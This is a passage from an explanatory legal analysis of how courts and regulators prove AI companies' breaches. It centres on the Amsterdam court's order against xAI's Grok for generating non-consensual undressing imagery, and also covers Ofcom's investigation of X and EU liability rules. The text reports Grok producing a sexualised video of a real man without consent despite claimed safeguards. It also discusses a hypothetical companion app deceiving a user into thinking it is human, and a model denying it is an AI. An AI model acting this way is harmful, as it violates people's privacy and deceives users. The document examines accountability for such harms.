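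Discrimination law can shift the legal burden of proof to the employer. In a 1989 case about the Danish employer Danfoss, men earned 6.85% more on average than women in the same grade, under a system of individual pay supplements that staff couldn't follow. The Court of Justice held that, because the system was opaque, Danfoss had to prove it didn't discriminate. EU directives have since made this a general rule outside criminal proceedings. Once the claimant shows facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the employer must prove there was none. An employer whose hiring tool passes 480 of 1,000 men and 360 of 1,000 women would be in a similar position to Danfoss. It couldn't meet that burden by saying it doesn't know how its supplier's model scores people.

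### What silence and missing records prove

In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop, where the apprentice removed the stones and wouldn't return them. The goldsmith didn't produce the jewel in court, so the judge told the jury to assume the stones were the finest that would fit the setting. Courts still reason this way when a party withholds evidence.

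Missing records can be evidence of a breach, depending on why they are missing. Suppose the authority's tests make it 60% likely that the companion app exceeded its limit in October, and the company says that its October logs are gone. If companies lose or withhold damaging logs 40% of the time and harmless logs 10% of the time, the missing logs multiply the odds of a breach by four, from 3:2 to 6:1. This raises the probability of a breach from 60% to about 86%. But if the company routinely deletes all its logs after 30 days, the October logs would be gone either way, and their absence would not be evidence of a breach.

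In American federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge tell a jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if the party that lost them meant to deprive the other side of them. If the party was merely careless, the judge can order only what is needed to cure the harm. The success of the news organisations' request for findings about the missing ChatGPT logs may therefore depend on why OpenAI did not keep them, although judges have wider powers against a party that disobeyed a court order.

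A refusal to explain a decision can count against a company even when it has no duty to explain. A German company twice rejected the software developer Galina Meister without an interview. The Court of Justice held in 2012 that she had no right to know whom it had hired, but that a court could treat its refusal to tell her anything as one of the facts supporting a presumption of discrimination.

A company's duty to answer is limited when it faces a fine. In *Orkem* (1989), the Court of Justice held that the Commission can demand documents and factual answers but can't force a company to admit the infringement. An AI company should therefore have to say which filter was running on 3 October. It could refuse to say whether it knew it was breaking the law, and a court should probably infer nothing from that refusal.

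Sometimes the gap is in a document that the law requires. The EU's Digital Services Act makes very large platforms assess the risks of their services every year. Vergnolle (2026) points out in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that X has produced three such reports without assessing Grok in any of them. In one, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system. If that is right, the omission is itself evidence of a breach, which the Commission can prove without counting images. X could reply that Grok was a separate service that it didn't have to assess. The Commission had not decided the matter when Vergnolle was writing, on 3 December 2026.

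### Offlimits v xAI

A Dutch court has had to decide how good an AI company's answer must be. On 4 February 2026, Offlimits, a foundation that combats online sexual abuse, wrote to xAI and two X companies. It demanded that they stop Grok from undressing real people without their consent and from producing child sexual abuse material. It got no reply at first, and on 19 February it applied for *kort geding*, the Dutch summary procedure for urgent cases. The Amsterdam District Court's *Interim judgment of 26 March 2026* (2026) recounts what happened next.

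On 6 March, six days before the hearing, the companies' lawyers wrote that their clients "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok permitted either kind of image. They said that xAI had strengthened its filters against sexualised images of children on about 4 January, and that safeguards had restricted images of real people in revealing clothing since at least 20 January.

The two sides met on 9 March, and Offlimits said that its tests could still produce such material. The lawyers wrote again that day to say they couldn't check this claim, and asked which account and tool Offlimits had used, the exact prompts, when it had run them and the results. This was a fair request. On 11 March, Offlimits sent examples generated on 9 March, after the meeting.

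The main exhibit was a set of screenshots from a sexualised video that Grok had made from a photograph of a real man. The companies didn't dispute that Grok had never checked whether he consented, or that it had processed his personal data. The judge provisionally found it sufficiently established that the video infringed his privacy and data protection rights. It was therefore plausible that Grok could still be used to make such images.

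The companies' answers then weakened their case. They said it was impossible to generate child sexual abuse material with Grok, but also that nobody could technically guarantee 100% compliance. The safeguards they described covered Grok's website and its feature inside X, and the judge couldn't see why they apparently didn't cover the standalone app.

The companies had also repeated Offlimits' prompts, and reported that the feature inside X refused them. The judge held that this wasn't enough to remove the doubt. A refusal on one interface is weak evidence about the others, and the judgment doesn't record how many times the companies tried or whether xAI had changed anything since 9 March. The companies had a good reason not to test prompts that mentioned a minor's age, because doing so is illegal, but without those tests they had no basis for saying that such images were impossible.

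Neither X company had argued that the platform does more to block unlawful images than Grok does to avoid making them. The judge therefore concluded that the doubt about whether Grok could still generate the images also applied to whether users could still share them on X.

The judge thought it significant that Grok had made the video on the same day as the lawyers' letter of categorical denial. That point rests on a mistaken date, as the judgment elsewhere dates the letter to 6 March. The error hardly matters, because the companies took the same position at the hearing.

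The English and Dutch versions of the judgment describe the companies' burden differently. In the English version, the companies "failed to demonstrate sufficiently" that their measures worked. The Dutch original, Rechtbank Amsterdam's *Vonnis in kort geding van 26 maart 2026* (2026), faults them for not making this sufficiently concrete, and credits Offlimits with making it plausible that there were justified doubts. The judge wanted specific facts about how well the safeguards worked, which is a lighter burden than proving that Grok never fails.

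The judge banned xAI from digitally undressing people who live in the Netherlands without their express consent, and from producing child sexual abuse material there. The two X companies may not offer Grok on the platform while it breaks these bans, although for the American company only the first ban counts. All three companies must confirm in writing that they have complied. The judgment sets a separate penalty for each company of €100,000 a day, capped at €10 million, so the total could reach €30 million. *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes* (Golunova, 2026) mentions only a single penalty and cap.

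Offlimits (2026) interprets the order as ending the function everywhere, because Grok doesn't check where the people in the pictures live. The order protects only residents of the Netherlands, but a company that can't identify them would have to block such images of everyone or start checking where people live.

The order took effect immediately, and the companies had four weeks to appeal. By early December 2026, neither an appeal nor a claim by Offlimits for penalties seems to have become public, though either could have gone unnoticed.

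### Why this was enough for an order but not for a fine

In *kort geding* the judge decides what is plausible, without applying the ordinary rules of evidence, and the result doesn't bind a court that later hears the full case. The order applies to future conduct, whereas a fine punishes what a company has already done. The judge observed that if the companies really made such images impossible, as they claimed, they wouldn't have to pay anything.

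Reasonable doubt about the safeguards counted against the companies in the Amsterdam case, but it would have to count in their favor in an EU case that can end in a fine.

| Question | What was enough in Amsterdam | What a fine would probably require |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Screenshots of a video | The original file, with evidence of how and when Offlimits obtained it |
| System | "Grok" | The interface, the type of account and, if possible, the version |
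| Consent | Grok didn't check for it | Whether the man had in fact agreed |
| Safeguards | Justified doubt that they worked | Proof that they fell short of what the law required |
| Responsibility | xAI controlled what Grok could do | xAI's own breach, often with intent or negligence |
| Extent | Examples from one day | How long the failure lasted and how many people it affected |

The judgment doesn't identify the man or say whether he had agreed to take part in the test. If he had, perhaps because he worked for Offlimits, a company facing a fine could argue that the test infringed nobody's rights, although the video would still show that Grok didn't check for consent.

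The companies also argued that users make the images and that Grok is only a tool they use. The judge replied that xAI controls Grok's functions and is therefore the right party to prevent unlawful images, whether or not it is liable for them. A court can order a company to stop doing something without deciding whether the company is liable, but it must decide that before fining the company for it.

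The companies received Offlimits' examples only one day before the hearing. Such short notice may be acceptable in an urgent case, but it would be hard to defend if the companies faced a fine. The Commission's procedure for AI models allows at least 21 days to respond before a fine.

### Ofcom's investigation of X

British law requires Ofcom to take several steps before it can fine a company. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that the regulator first needs reasonable grounds to believe that X has broken its duties under the Online Safety Act. Ofcom then issues a provisional notice with its evidence, and X can respond before Ofcom makes a final decision. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

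Early in the case, Ofcom ran its own tests of X and Grok. Its researchers used Ofcom-managed accounts and devices in February and March 2026, according to its *Transparency notice* (2023, since updated). They recorded what they observed and kept contact with other users to a minimum. The notice is public, so X could have known that the tests were under way. Ofcom began a later round of compliance checks on several platforms in summer 2026, for which it planned to use accounts that nobody could trace to it where necessary.

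On 14 October, Ofcom announced that it had found a fault in X's age checks. Users who hadn't shown they were adults could still open pornography behind an age gate. Ofcom said this could happen only "under specific conditions" and that the fault wasn't directly related to the reports about Grok. It hasn't said whether its own test accounts revealed the fault.

X made changes immediately. Ofcom then stopped investigating whether X had met its duties to assess risks to children, protect them from harmful content and handle complaints about such content. It made no findings on these duties, although it may return to them if it gets new information. Ofcom is still investigating whether X met its duties to protect people from illegal content, including intimate image abuse.

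A regulator with limited staff can reasonably concentrate on more serious allegations once a company has fixed a lesser problem. But X's fix has left open whether it broke the law before October. The children's safety duties had applied since July 2025, and a parent who wanted to sue over that period couldn't cite an official finding. To make one, Ofcom would have had to establish what the specific conditions were and whether X's measures were nevertheless good enough.

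The Amsterdam judge issued an order 50 days after Offlimits' first letter. Ofcom's investigation was still open on 2 December, almost eleven months after it began, and Ofcom had not issued a provisional notice. It has promised another update before the end of the year. In the most serious cases, the regulator can ask a court to make internet providers block a site or make payment companies and advertisers withdraw from it, including on an interim basis.

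### Acting before the full proof is ready

The European Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings on a *prima facie* finding under Article 5(3) of Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, meaning that the evidence points to an infringement at first sight. It must also show that the matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects.

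EU judges have considered the same phrase in competition law. In *La Cinq v Commission* (1992), a case about a French television channel, the Court of First Instance held that the Commission had asked for too much, because a prima facie infringement doesn't require the certainty that a final decision does. By analogy, the Commission could probably act if a few well-recorded outputs showed a model giving detailed help with a biological weapon and the provider failed to explain its safeguards. It would struggle to show the same urgency for a model that occasionally denies being an AI.

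Penalties for withholding information also make proof easier, because the authority can punish the obstruction without proving the original suspicion. In 2024 the Commission fined International Flavors & Fragrances €15.9 million after an employee deleted WhatsApp messages with a competitor during an inspection.

Such penalties work only if they exceed what the company would lose by answering truthfully. In October 2025, Ofcom fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring requests for information, plus £100 a day for up to 60 days. A company hiding a serious breach might prefer to pay that. The AI Act has a similar weakness at national level. A company that gives a national authority incomplete or misleading information risks a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of its turnover, while one that breaks the transparency duties in Article 50 risks up to €15 million or 3%. For providers of general-purpose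 models, the maximum fine is the same for giving incomplete or misleading information as for breaching their other duties.

### Presumptions in claims for compensation

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, contains the most detailed rules on what happens when a company does not answer. It covers compensation claims for harm from defective products, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must have their national rules in place by 9 December 2026. The rules apply to products that reach the market after that date, so courts will probably have to decide when an update turns an existing chatbot into a new product.

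Suppose a user of a future version of the companion app believes for months that it is a person, learns the truth and develops diagnosed depression. Under Article 9, the user must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, such as the conversations and the diagnosis. The court must then order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as is necessary and proportionate, while protecting its trade secrets.

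If the company doesn't comply, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the app was defective. The court must also presume this if the app broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm.

The user still has to prove that the defect caused the depression, but the court also presumes this if the app was defective and the harm is typical of such a defect. If the user faces excessive difficulties despite the disclosure, particularly because of technical complexity, the user only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can rebut all of these presumptions, for example with test results or logs.

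An authority can't use these presumptions to impose a fine, though its findings may help a claimant show that a product broke a safety requirement. The directive covers only some kinds of harm, such as injury, medically recognised psychological damage and damage to property. An invasion of privacy isn't enough on its own, so a person whom Grok had undressed in an image would need to show that the image had made them ill. The companion app's company could also argue that a false statement is information rather than a product defect. In 2025 the Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate directive that would have made it easier to prove claims based on an AI company's fault.

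### Whether a company can prove that its safeguards work

Companies object that these rules can require the impossible. Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026) reports xAI's argument that it couldn't stop all abuse of its tools and shouldn't be penalised for what malicious users do. AlgorithmWatch (2026), which usually criticises technology companies, similarly argues that under the EU's ban on non-consensual intimate images, providers with appropriate safeguards shouldn't be liable when someone gets around them. It is particularly worried about open-source AI.

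The objection is strong against an order that forbids every failure. Suppose 10,000 people a day ask Grok for images that the Dutch order forbids, and its filters stop 99.99% of the requests. On average, one request a day would get through, and about 63% of days would have at least one failure. If Offlimits could prove a failure on each of those days, xAI would reach its €10 million cap in a little over five months.

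In practice, Offlimits would again bear the burden of proof, because under Dutch law the party that claims penalties has to prove the breaches. Offlimits' director, Robbert Hoving, told reporters that "the burden is on the company" to make sure that nobody uses its tools this way, which fairly describes who has to install the safeguards but not who has to prove each later failure. A company can ask the court to lift or reduce a penalty if compliance is impossible.

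Most laws also require something that a company can prove. When the EU was negotiating its ban on nudification apps, the European Parliament's position exempted systems whose "effective safety measures" prevent users from making the images, according to its summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the provisional deal referred to "reasonable safety measures". The final text kept a standard of this kind, which a provider can meet without proving that its safeguards never fail.

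xAI's difficulty in Amsterdam came largely from what it chose to claim. One video was enough to contradict the statement that Grok can't make such images. If xAI had instead reported 50 failures in 50,000 test requests, spread over the website, the app and the feature inside X, the true failure rate for requests of that kind would probably lie between 0.08% and 0.13%. The judge might still have granted the order, but Offlimits would have had to argue that this rate was too high or that the test had missed the prompts people really use.

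A company can't always gather such evidence. Testing whether a model will produce child sexual abuse material is a crime in many countries, which is why the British government proposed in November 2025 to let authorised organisations do it. The developer of an open-source model can test it before release but can't see what people later do with their copies, or fix those copies when somebody finds a way around the safeguards. That developer therefore wouldn't have all the records a court could expect from xAI.
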